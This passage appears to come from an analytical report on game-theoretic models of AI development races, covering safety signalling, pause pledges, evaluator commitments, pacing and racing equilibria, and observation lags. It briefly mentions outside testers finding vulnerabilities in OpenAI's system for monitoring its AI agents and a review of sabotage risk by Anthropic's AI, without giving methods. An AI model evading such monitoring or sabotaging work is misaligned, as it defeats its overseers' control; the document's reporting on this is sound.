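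The informed developer, which commits first, takes more precautions than the danger itself calls for, because a safety level of 0.6 wouldn't convince its rival. Racing makes the rival harder to convince. If each unit of the rival's safety is worth another 0.1 to the informed developer because it slows the rival down, the required level rises to 0.79. A developer that warns about AI without giving anything up may be sincere, but its rivals can't distinguish it from one that only wants them to slow down.

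In Brandt's model of pollution cuts, a country's early action showed that cuts were cheap. Leading by example shows that an action is worthwhile even if it is expensive. Both signals depend on precautions that others can see and that are hard to fake. If the first developer could secretly drop its precautions once its rival had responded, they would be easy to fake and the example would stop working.

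### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. The news site Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

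Anthropic's old pledge was public, but it was not a commitment in the sense used here, because the company could revise it after its rivals had seen it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of how institutions govern AI, notes that nobody can compel a leading AI company to change, delay or withdraw a system. The same applies to OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety policies. When a developer promises to pause under certain conditions, rivals also have only the promise to respond to until those conditions arise.

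The new condition looks much like the rule for a leader that wants to stay in front in the winner-takes-all game, where a larger lead allows more safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) measures such a lead in time. It supposes that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developer stopped advancing, so the leader could pause for about a year before being overtaken.

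By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for companies to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced their support. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes the problem the call was meant to address: a company that pauses alone may give up its position and years of effort without making anyone safer. The essay adds that Amodei sees a limit to slowing down among democracies, because of the perceived need to stay ahead of China.

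OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own safety policies after Anthropic's, so this history doesn't simply show Anthropic committing alone and giving up when its rivals didn't follow. They may have been following Anthropic's example, or responding to the same outside pressure. The White House had negotiated voluntary safety commitments with leading AI companies in 2023, before any of the three policies appeared.

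It is also unclear what caused the change in February 2026. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that competition wears down voluntary commitments, since a company that weakens its standards gives others a commercial reason to do the same. That fits the new condition about a competitor's position. But Anthropic might also have changed its mind about how much a lone pause would help, which would have led to the same wording even if no rival had cut any precautions. The revision shows that the pledge was reversible, so we can't learn from it how rivals would have responded to an irreversible one.

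### The pledge to admit outside evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic also committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, without waiting for its rivals. Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported that month. This looks like a visible first move followed by reciprocal caution.

A developer gives up much less by matching a pledge to accept evaluators than by matching a pause. Evaluators may slow some work and find embarrassing problems, but the pledge doesn't limit how fast either company develops. *Who Can Say No?* proposes another first step, which it says is designed to minimise the disadvantage of going first, in which a company discloses how it is governed but not what its systems can do. Rivals may readily copy steps like these but still refuse one that would lose them the lead.

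More safety work at every lab could still reduce the danger. In Gan's model, if every lab raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, even though the labs respond by racing faster. If a common rule also set the labs' speed, the chance would be about 4%.

Outsiders did examine both companies' safety work that autumn. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report on misalignment in high-stakes settings and the risks from automated research. It published the two reviews on 20 October and 5 November. On 22 October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.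 METR didn't connect any of this work to the September pledges in its announcements.

The two companies were also working with outside evaluators long before September. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its AI, and a pre-release assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a joint assessment, published as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR thanked them for giving it more direct access to non-public information than it had in earlier work with companies. The testing at OpenAI could therefore have been the next step in an existing relationship.

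Another possible explanation is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed on 29 September. As Gan describes it, this voluntary agreement calls for each company to have an independent external auditor or evaluator. From then on, OpenAI had two public reasons to admit evaluators: Anthropic's example and its own signature. Separating their effects would require knowing what OpenAI had planned before Anthropic's announcement, or finding a company that had seen Anthropic go first but had neither signed the accord nor worked with METR.

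## Can repeated observation keep both developers careful?

Repeated observation can keep two developers careful if each would lose more from its rival's response to corner-cutting than it could gain before that response comes. It does little if a short burst of corner-cutting can win a decisive prize, or if the danger is so low that both developers would rather race than be careful together.

### Why a later response matters

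Suppose that every year two developers face the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from the first section. Each gets 3 if both are careful, 2 if both are careless, and 4 if it alone is careless.

Now suppose each developer starts out careful, sees what the other did each year, and cuts corners for good once the other has done so. After each year, the race continues with probability δ. Staying careful is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. Cutting corners is worth 4 in the first year and 2 in every later year, for a total of 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Staying careful is better if δ is above one half. When δ is 80%, staying careful is worth 15 and cutting corners is worth 12. When δ is 40%, the figures are 5 and 5.33, so the developer cuts corners.

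All of this depends on observation. A developer whose rival never noticed anything could collect 4 every year.

Keeping both developers careful also depends on their not knowing when the race will end. If both can foresee the final year, neither has to fear a later response, so both are careless in it. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the year before, so they are careless in that year too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Game designers often avoid this problem with an uncertain ending. The race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The problem may be harder to avoid in a real race, because it could have a natural last round, when somebody wins.

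### A race in rounds

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied this problem with a repeated race in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, an earlier version of *To regulate or not*, which the first section introduced. A safe developer needs W rounds to finish and pays a safety cost c in each. An unsafe developer pays no safety cost and works s times as fast, so it finishes in W/s rounds. The developers share a market worth b in every round, and the first to finish wins a prize B, which they split if they tie.

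A developer that cuts corners in every round has a probability p of suffering a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. If it cuts corners in only half the rounds, the probability is p/2. In each round, there is also a separate chance that someone exposes its unsafe work, in which case it loses that round's revenue.

Developers follow one of three strategies. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some play tit-for-tat, starting with a safe round. Han and colleagues call the third strategy "conditionally safe", and we call developers who follow it "copiers".

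A copier always knows its rival's last move, even when nobody has exposed it, so the chance of exposure measures only how well customers or regulators can detect unsafe work. When Han and colleagues report that copying works even under weak monitoring, they mean weak monitoring by these outsiders.

### How strategies spread

Nobody in this model works out a best response. A population of, say, 100 developers meets in pairs, and from time to time one developer compares its average payoff with another's. It adopts the other's strategy with probability

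1/(1 + exp(−β(f₂ − f₁)))

where f₁ is its own payoff, f₂ is the other's, and β measures how strongly payoffs influence the choice. If β is 0.1, a developer adopts a strategy that earns 10 more than its own 73% of the time, and one that earns 10 less 27% of the time. Very occasionally, a developer tries a strategy at random.

In the long run, the population spends nearly all its time with everyone using the same strategy, and the model calculates the share of time each strategy prevails. With two strategies in a large population, imitation favours whichever earns more against opponents split evenly between the two.

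### When the prize is near

In the main example, the prize is 10,000, the market is worth 4 per round, safety costs 1 per round, and an unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, so the market hardly matters.

If we ignore the market and the safety cost, two safe developers share the prize and average 50 per round each. An unsafe developer finishes in about 67 rounds, so it averages 150 per round if it wins the whole prize, or 75 if it ties with another unsafe developer. A 60% chance of disaster lowers these averages to 60 and 30. Each developer then does better by being unsafe, whether its rival is safe (60 compared with 50) or unsafe (30 compared with nothing), although both would do better if both were safe than if both were unsafe (50 compared with 30).

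Against a copier, the unsafe developer still takes the whole prize and averages 60. The copier works safely in round one, sees that its rival did not, and matches its rival's speed from round two. By then it is half a round's work behind, and it never catches up.

Developers do better when all are safe than when all are unsafe if the risk p exceeds 1 − 1/s, which is 33% in this example. Imitation favours safety only if p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78%. Adding copiers changes neither threshold. In one of Han and colleagues' calculations, a population facing a 75% risk spends 81% of its time with everyone always unsafe. At a 90% risk, it spends almost no time in that state, and the always-safe strategy and copying each prevail about half the time.

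Keeping developers careful is harder when there are more of them. In the version for larger groups, a copier works safely only if everyone else did so in the previous round. With five developers, the 78% threshold rises to 94%, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from the other four.

### When the prize is distant

If the race takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so the developers earn nearly all their income from the market. Suppose nobody exposes unsafe work. Two safe developers each earn 1 per round, which is half the market minus the cost of safety. An unsafe developer earns 2.4 per round against one that is always safe, because its speed gives it 60% of the market. Against a copier it earns about 2, because the copier matches its speed from the second round.

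With a 55% risk of disaster, these two figures fall to 1.08 and 0.9. A developer therefore gains by cutting corners against one that is always safe, but not against a copier. The copier still loses the first round, but there are now a million rounds, so that loss does not affect the result.

By the formulas in *To regulate or not*, imitation favours the always-safe strategy over the always-unsafe one only if the risk is above 64%, but it favours copying if the risk is above 25%. Copying keeps this advantage until the chance of exposure approaches 40% per round. Beyond that, unsafe developers lose so much from exposure that a copier harms itself by working unsafely too.

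The 25% figure is probably too favourable to copying. In the model's description, a developer's risk is proportional to its number of unsafe rounds, and a copier that meets an unsafe rival is unsafe in every round but the first. Yet the payoff formula assigns the copier no risk of disaster. If the copier ran the same risk as its rival, the threshold would be 50%. Copying would still do better than unconditional safety, but by much less.

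A risk of 50% is also the point above which the developers earn more if everyone is safe. Under the original formula, copying therefore keeps them safe at risks between 25% and 50%, where they would earn more if they all cut corners. *To regulate or not* treats this as a problem and suggests that governments might need to encourage risk-taking when the prize is distant. But it measures social welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to anyone outside the race.

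Copying can also preserve unsafe behaviour as easily as safe behaviour. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* adds a copier that starts with an unsafe round. Two copiers that start safely stay safe for the whole race, and two that start unsafely stay unsafe. If one of each kind meet, they alternate, so one of them is unsafe in every round. When developers strongly imitate success in this model, the always-unsafe strategy dominates at a maximum risk of 10%, the copier that starts unsafely at 60%, and the copier that starts safely at 90%. So at 60%, the developers that prevail respond to each other's safety but are still unsafe.

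### What networks change

In the basic model, any developer can race against and imitate any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead puts developers on a network, where each one races against and imitates only its neighbours. On a square grid, where everyone has four neighbours, the results barely change.

The results change a good deal on a scale-free network, in which most developers have a few links and a handful have very many. When the prize is near, unsafe development becomes much less common, especially if a developer's neighbours also tend to be linked to each other. The range of risks at which regulation is needed shrinks but does not disappear. When the prize is distant, the network sometimes makes unsafe development more common, even at risks where everyone would be better off if all developed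 safely.

The hubs seem to be responsible. When the prize is near, they tend to be safer than other developers, and their neighbours copy them because they are successful. This effect depends on how the model measures success. A developer's payoff is the total from all its races, so a hub with many races can earn far more than its neighbours. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's payoff by its number of links, the results are almost the same as on the square grid.

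The researchers also tried making some developers permanently safe, beginning with the best connected. When the prize was near, converting a few hubs sharply reduced unsafe development in the rest of the network. When it was distant, converting only the largest hub, one developer out of 1,000, was usually enough to make the whole population safe.

However, this is weak evidence about visible caution. Every developer on these networks is either always safe or always unsafe until it adopts a new strategy, so none responds to what a particular rival has just done. Cimpeanu and colleagues expect copiers to add little when the prize is near and more when it is distant, at least on networks without hubs. A population of 1,000 imitators is also a loose analogy for the handful of companies that build the most capable AI systems.

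### Pacing and racing

Developers in the evolutionary model consider only past payoffs. The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* look ahead, and each considers how its rival will respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm's speed ranges from 0 to 1, and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety knowledge advances at a rate g, also between 0 and 1. The hazard is zero until the more capable firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, and from then on it never falls as the gap grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

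Until then, a firm with capability A₁ whose rival has capability A₂ earns profit at the rate

exp(αA₁ − βA₂)

where α measures how much its own progress raises its profit and β how much its rival's progress lowers it. α is larger than β, so both firms profit if they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh focus on two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and a firm that is ahead chooses when to slow down so that the other can catch up. Once they are level, both advance as fast as safety knowledge does. Pacing firms still race if safety knowledge is too far behind to be worth waiting for.

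Which of these strategies can last depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a permanent race, starting from the edge of safety, worth exactly what it is worth under the actual hazard. The theorem compares it with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α:

- Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium of the kind they study has firms that start level at the edge of safety pacing together permanently.
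- Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

In this theorem, strategies depend only on the current state of the race, not on how the firms got there.

The cutoffs measure the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down. If it drops from full speed to g alone, its profit growth falls by (1 − g)α. If its rival slows down as well, the firm gets back (1 − g)β, which reduces the loss to (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard lies between these two losses, slowing down is worthwhile only if the rival does too.

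### Why the same slowdown can pay or not pay

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. If the firms race from the edge of safety, the chance of a disaster reaches about 80% within one unit of time. Racing can still tempt them because, at this discount rate, a profit one unit of time away is worth only 5% as much as a profit today.

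One firm is exactly at the edge of safety and leads by 0.1. If both firms race, profits grow at rate 1, and the leader's payoff is 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit rate.

Suppose the leader slows to 0.5 while its rival continues at full speed. The rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then, the leader's profit stays constant because its rival's progress cancels the benefit of its own, and it earns a total of 0.1504. Discounting reduces the value of everything after that to about 55%. If the rival keeps racing, the leader can do no better than race too, which adds about 55% of 0.3448, or 0.1892. The leader's total is 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start.

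If the rival instead paces once it has caught up, the two firms advance together without danger. That is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 from the moment they are level, which adds 0.2195 and brings the leader's total to 0.370. The leader gives up the same lead as it does against a racing rival, but the safety it gains is permanent rather than brief.

The table repeats the calculation for two other hazards, one in each of the remaining regions.

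| Effective hazard | Leader races at once | Leader slows down, rival never does | Leader slows down, rival paces after catching up | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.370 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.340 | 0.370 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.322 | 0.370 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 1.2, the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, because the leader's capability determines the danger. When two firms are level and one keeps racing, the danger grows whether or not the other slows down.

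In the middle row, both firms prefer pacing together to racing, but they cannot tell which will happen from seeing each other's capability. The leader needs to know what its rival will do after catching up, but it must give up its lead before it can find out.

In this model, a follower can't reassure the leader by slowing down too. A careful leader wants its rival to catch up quickly, because the firms can begin to pace together only once they are level, and a longer delay makes waiting less attractive to the leader.

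For the same reason, a large lead can make the leader less careful. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, if the lead in the example were more than about 0.29, the leader would gain more by racing forever than by slowing down at once, even if its rival were sure to pace later. In the 2013 game, a larger lead always lets the leader take more care. The games differ because the leader in the 2013 game has to protect its lead until it wins, whereas here it has to give the lead up.

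### Safety progress that helps and safety progress that hurts

Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is easier to sustain when safety knowledge advances faster, since firms then give up less growth by keeping pace with it. Patience also helps if the hazard keeps rising during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers that come later.

Making the technology less dangerous at a given distance beyond safety has the opposite effect. Suppose the hazard beyond the edge of safety is a constant 0.9 and an invention reduces it to 0.4, below the lower cutoff. Before the invention, the firms could have paced together with no risk. Now each would rather race, because racing together is worth 0.417 and pacing together is still worth 0.4. If they race forever, a disaster is certain to happen eventually. This is a more extreme version of the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues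 found.

The firms accept this because they count only their own discounted profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm a disaster does to society.

### The threat of a permanent race

Another way to support pacing is to punish any departure from it. Both firms pace as long as neither has ever stopped pacing, and if either does stop, both race forever. Economists call this strategy a grim trigger, and the two developers at the start of this section use it.

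For example, with the hazard at a constant 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, pacing together is worth 0.4 to each firm. If one firm started racing and its rival kept pacing regardless, the racing firm's profit would grow at 1.5 and its payoff would be 1/(3 − 1.5 + 0.9) = 0.417, so it would do better by racing. But if the rival sees the acceleration and immediately races too, the firm that raced first gets only 0.345, so it does better to keep pacing.

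The threat of a visible response makes a difference only when the hazard is between the cutoffs. At a hazard of 0.3, a deserter gets 0.435 even when its rival retaliates, so the threat doesn't deter it. At 1.2, no threat is needed, because a deserter gets only 0.370 even when its rival does nothing.

The threat of a permanent race works only if a firm would carry it out. Even a firm that fears disaster has reason to race once its rival does, because the rival drives up the danger either way. Staying slow would lose the firm profit without making it safer. Fudenberg and Koh prove that racing is a best response to a racing rival from any position, provided that the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff. Under that condition, and for a wide range of profit functions, permanent pacing is sustainable if and only if each firm always values it at least as much as a permanent race.

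Under a grim trigger, one misread acceleration would start a race that ends in disaster. The pacing strategy from the theorem is more forgiving and works above the same lower cutoff. If one firm gets ahead, the other races until it catches up, and then both can pace again, as long as capability has not moved too far beyond safety. Both strategies rely on firms responding quickly. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms see each other's progress late, and in *Racing to Ruin* they find that very noisy monitoring can let both firms race forever.

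Repeated observation can also help firms keep to a more profitable but more dangerous arrangement, enforced by the same kind of threat. For sufficiently patient firms facing a constant hazard between the cutoffs, Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which the firms take turns. One races beyond the edge of safety while the other waits, then they swap, and any departure from this pattern starts a permanent race. Both firms earn more than they would by pacing, but they run a risk that pacing would have avoided.

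### Is there a finish line?

Fudenberg and Koh's race ends only if there is a disaster. A firm that falls behind earns less, but it can keep developing and catch up if its rival slows down. In this respect their race resembles the distant-prize race of Han and colleagues, where copying works. Their results would probably not hold if the first firm to reach some level of capability won everything, because the last stretch before that level would be like the near-prize race, in which retaliation comes too late to matter.

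People who disagree about whether AI companies could restrain each other may therefore be disagreeing about the prize for winning. Someone who expects a long commercial rivalry has much more reason to think that future responses will keep developers careful than someone who expects the first superintelligent system to give its owner a permanent advantage. Han and colleagues suggest that merely announcing that very powerful AI is about to arrive could make developers race harder and take fewer precautions.

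### Watching speed instead of safety

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model see each other's capability and can be careful only by slowing down. The theorem therefore shows that firms can sustain restraint when they see each other's progress. Applying it to visible testing or security is an inference, because the model includes neither.

Developers in the evolutionary model do respond to each other's safety choices, but there too they could infer those choices from speed, because an unsafe developer always works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. In practice, a careful developer may be fast because it has more computing power, and a careless one may not be noticeably faster. A copier that judged safety by speed would then punish the careful developer and overlook the careless one.

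## What if caution is seen late or inaccurately?

Delay generally makes caution harder to sustain. If a developer secretly speeds up, it profits for longer before its rival responds, and a developer that stops racing has to wait longer for its rival to stop. Errors can lead two developers to retaliate against each other even when both have been careful. In theory, even very rare errors can also make a public commitment worthless, but in a laboratory, people still responded to commitments they could see only imperfectly.

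### A lag between building a system and showing it

The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* normally see each other's progress immediately. Real AI companies may have stronger systems in-house than those they have released, so Fudenberg and Koh also study a version with a fixed lag, L, between developing a system and deploying it. Until a firm deploys a system, its rival can't see it, and the system neither earns profits nor creates danger.

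Suppose two firms are pacing, and one secretly switches to full speed. Nothing changes in public until L has passed, when that firm's faster systems start to appear. Its rival then begins to race too, but the rival's faster systems take another L to reach the market. By then the firm that sped up first has a lead of (1 − g)L, where g is the speed at which safety knowledge advances. It keeps this lead permanently, because neither firm can go faster than full speed.

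Whether the lead is worth starting a race for depends on the hazard. The boundaries are the two cutoffs from the pacing theorem:

- Below the lower cutoff, the firms can't sustain pacing at any lag, however short.
- Between the cutoffs, they can sustain it if the lag is no longer than a certain limit.
- Above the upper cutoff, they can sustain it at any lag, because a firm prefers to pace even if its rival never responds.

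The table is a worked example that applies their formula to the numbers used earlier (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5), with a constant hazard beyond the edge of safety. The cutoffs are still 0.5 and 1, and pacing together is still worth 0.4 to each firm.

| Hazard | Payoff for racing first if the rival responds at once | Payoff for racing first if the rival never responds | Longest lag that allows pacing |
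|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.556 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.370 | Any |

With these numbers and a constant hazard λ, racing first is worth

1/(1.5 + λ) − 0.5 exp(−(1.5 + λ)L) / ((1.5 + λ)(2 + λ))

The first term is the payoff if the rival never responds. The second is what the response costs the firm, and it shrinks as the lag grows. At a hazard of 0.9, racing first is worth 0.382 if the lag is 0.3, which is less than the 0.4 from pacing. If the lag is 1, it is worth 0.410, so the firm races. Setting the expression equal to 0.4 gives the longest lag:

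L* = −ln[0.8(1 − λ)(2 + λ)] / (1.5 + λ)

The limit rises steeply with the hazard because a more dangerous race is a worse punishment. At a hazard of 0.9, a firm would need a lead of about 0.30 to gain from racing, which would raise its profits 36% above what they would be if its rival had kept level. At a hazard of 0.6, a lead of 0.04 is enough, which would raise its profits by about 4%.

These times are hard to convert into months. If one unit were a year, the profits of two racing firms would grow 2.7-fold annually, which is conceivable, but the firms would also value a profit a year away at only 5% of the same profit today. The example shows how strongly the longest lag depends on the danger, but it is little help in estimating how quickly real companies would have to learn about each other.

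A short lag also makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. In this version the firms start even, so neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone, and joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag and every hazard.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their unreleased systems. According to their result, this would matter only between the cutoffs. The rival would also have to see the evaluator's findings, so reporting only to the company's board or to a government would not shorten the lag. They also assume that unreleased systems are harmless, which leaves out accidents during internal testing and use.

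### How far a race goes when stopping is visible

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study a more drastic kind of caution. Two firms advance their technology at the same constant speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. It keeps earning money from its existing technology, but its profits shrink if its rival continues. The danger comes only from development, depends on the more advanced firm's technology, and disappears once both firms have stopped. Since stopping is irreversible, a firm that sees its rival stop knows the rival won't resume.

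If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race can't go beyond a certain point. If a firm's rival stays at the firm's current level, going a little further raises the firm's profits by some percentage but adds some chance of disaster. The race's upper limit is the point at which that added chance has risen to equal the percentage gain in profits. A firm that sees its rival stop there has no reason to go on alone, so each firm knows that it can end the race by stopping, which is better for it than racing on side by side.

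The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. Competition can't make the firms stop sooner, because in this model a rival's progress never reduces a firm's percentage gain from going further.

In one of the paper's examples, the firms divide a market according to their technology. When they are level, further progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.8, of which 0.3 comes from better products and 0.5 from taking the rival's customers. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4, so it reaches 0.8 after about 3.5 units of time, which is the upper limit. The lower limit is about 1.9.

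The race is dangerous even with a limit. Under these formulas, the chance of a disaster is about 44% by the lower limit and 78% by the upper one. In the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh calculate for this case, one firm has the role of stopping first, and both firms go all the way to the upper limit.

### A war of attrition

Now suppose that news of a stop takes a random time to arrive. A firm that receives the news learns that its rival has stopped but not when, and a firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing. Meanwhile, a firm that has stopped falls further behind, and the disaster it hoped to prevent can still happen.

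Each firm therefore wants its rival to stop first. Economists call this a war of attrition, in which each side becomes worse off the longer the contest lasts but wants the other to give in first. Fudenberg and Koh trace the continuous-time version to the biologist John Maynard Smith, who used it in 1974 to study conflicts between animals.

The paper's main example has a constant hazard of 1, so a race lasts one unit of time on average before a disaster ends it. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25, and the discount rate is 0.1. If news were instant, both firms would stop immediately. The table applies the paper's formulas to an average news delay of 0.1 and gives payoffs per unit of a firm's current profit rate.

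| What happens | Payoff to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
| The rival has stopped, and the firm races until it hears | 9.5 |
| The firm stops first, and the rival races until it hears | 8.9 |
| Both firms race forever | 1.2 |

The firms do best if they settle on a moment to stop together. If they can't, each gains about 0.6 by stopping second. But when a disaster is likely within one unit of time, holding out for that gain is dangerous, so neither firm does so for long. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if news travels fast enough, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, and the average distance they go beyond the upper limit shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay. The proof requires that the hazard stay bounded and that a firm always be harmed while its rival races.

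If news is very slow, racing forever becomes an equilibrium too. In the example, the news has to arrive at a rate of at least

rα/(λ − α + β)

to prevent this, where α and β are the effects of a firm's own and its rival's progress on its profits. With the numbers above, that is an average delay of 15 units. A disaster would usually come long before then. At this boundary, a firm that stops has only a 1 in 16 chance that its rival will hear in time, but stopping is still as good as racing because a safe ending is worth so much more. Delay alone therefore has to be extreme to make endless racing possible in this example. The formula is less forgiving when firms are impatient or when the hazard is lower.

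### When faster news makes things worse

The second force in *Racing to Ruin* is the fear that a rival may never stop. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm is either rational or "crazy" (it will race whatever happens), and that neither firm knows the other's type.

Two rational firms can still avoid an endless race by stopping together at a known moment. Faster news of a rival's stop makes this harder, because a firm that doubts its rival is tempted to keep racing past that moment until it has confirmation, and it loses little by waiting if confirmation comes quickly. The firms can also stop in turn, with the second following when it hears that the first has stopped. Faster news helps here because the first firm spends less time stopped while its rival is still racing.

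In the example, suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If the average delay is longer than about 2.3 units, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria. If the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, rational firms race forever in every equilibrium and a disaster is certain. If it is shorter than about 0.6, a firm gains by stopping first against a rival that would race until it learned the firm had stopped, and every equilibrium has some chance that two rational firms do not race forever. An inspection scheme that cut the delay from three units to one would therefore remove any chance of cooperation, but cutting it to half a unit would restore that chance.

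A firm would stop even when it is 92% sure that its rival won't, because a joint stop is worth 10, and if the rival never stops, stopping lowers the firm's payoff only from about 1.2 to 0.7. If the technology were less dangerous, the firm would need to be much more confident that its rival would stop.

Faster news also backfires like this only within a narrow range of beliefs. By the paper's formulas, the believed chance that the rival is rational must be between about 7% and 12%. Below 7%, a joint stop isn't possible even with slow news. Above 12%, as news gets faster, stopping first becomes worthwhile before stopping together becomes impossible. The danger exists in the model, but it is a weak argument against transparency in general.

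In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm learns late that its rival has sped up, while in *Racing to Ruin* it learns late that its rival has stopped. A real company that halts development can usually resume it, so its rival would have to worry about both delays.

### Can a commitment survive small errors?

In the earlier product example, the first developer committed to a safety level of 0.293, and its rival saw that level exactly and chose 0.238. Bagwell found that the slightest error in what the second player sees can eliminate the benefit of committing first.

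Suppose the rival's reading is almost always right, but any reading is possible whatever the first developer does. If the rival is certain that the first developer has chosen a safety level of 0.293, it will dismiss a reading of 0.22 as a mistake and stay at 0.238. The first developer can then drop to 0.221, which suits it better, without changing the rival's choice. A rival that foresees this won't choose 0.238. The only levels that neither wants to change are 0.214 for each, the same as when they choose simultaneously. The chance of avoiding disaster falls from 58.5% to 51%, however rare the errors are.

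Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on considering only pure strategies, in which nobody randomises. If the first player usually commits but occasionally doesn't, the second can no longer dismiss an unexpected reading as an error. They showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium, with some randomising, that is close to the full-commitment outcome when errors are rare. The theory they proposed for choosing between equilibria selects this one.

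Bagwell's example has two players with two options each. The leader would like to commit to an action that makes the follower give way, and the follower wants to give way only if the leader has committed. When signals are 99% accurate, the leader commits 99% of the time in the equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens favour. A signal that the leader hasn't committed is then equally likely to be true or false, because a correctly reported non-commitment (1% × 99%) is as common as a wrongly reported commitment (99% × 1%). The follower is indifferent at those odds, and it gives way just often enough that the leader doesn't gain by abandoning its commitment. There are two other equilibria, in which the leader commits 1% of the time or never. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, calculated that the high-commitment equilibrium exists as long as signals are at least 75%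 accurate.

Similar problems arise if the follower can see the leader's action perfectly but looking slightly reduces its payoff. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games the equilibrium payoffs are then the same as if nobody could look. A follower that is sure what it would see has no reason to look, so the leader has no reason to keep its commitment. Commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational and sometimes make mistakes. For games with more than two players, *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) found that small observation errors can eliminate some equilibria of the error-free game, but that at least one of its outcomes nearly always survives approximately.

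### Testing Bagwell's result on students

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the theory on 120 economics students in Berlin. They divided the students into three groups of 40, each with 20 leaders and 20 followers, and used signals that were 100%, 99% or 90% accurate. Everyone played five rounds, each against a new opponent, so nobody could build a reputation.

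A leader who committed earned 4.80 marks if the follower gave way and 1.60 if not. A leader who didn't commit earned 6.40 if the follower gave way and 3.20 if not. The follower did best by giving way to a leader who had committed (2.40 rather than 0.80) and standing firm against one who hadn't (4.80 rather than 3.20). In the noisy groups, leaders wrote their choice inside an envelope, and a numbered chip drawn from an urn determined whether the signal written on the outside was correct. Followers opened the envelope only after deciding.

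The table shows how many of the 20 leaders committed in each round.

| Accuracy of the signal | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| 99% | 13 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| 90% | 7 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 14 |

Bagwell's pure equilibrium predicts that no leader will commit in the noisy groups. At 90% accuracy, the first round partly fits this prediction, since only 7 leaders committed, but that number doubled by the last round. At 99% accuracy, nearly all leaders were committing by the end. Huck and Müller think commitment fell in the group with perfect signals because the students found the game too simple and got bored. The journal article, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four versions of the game and also finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

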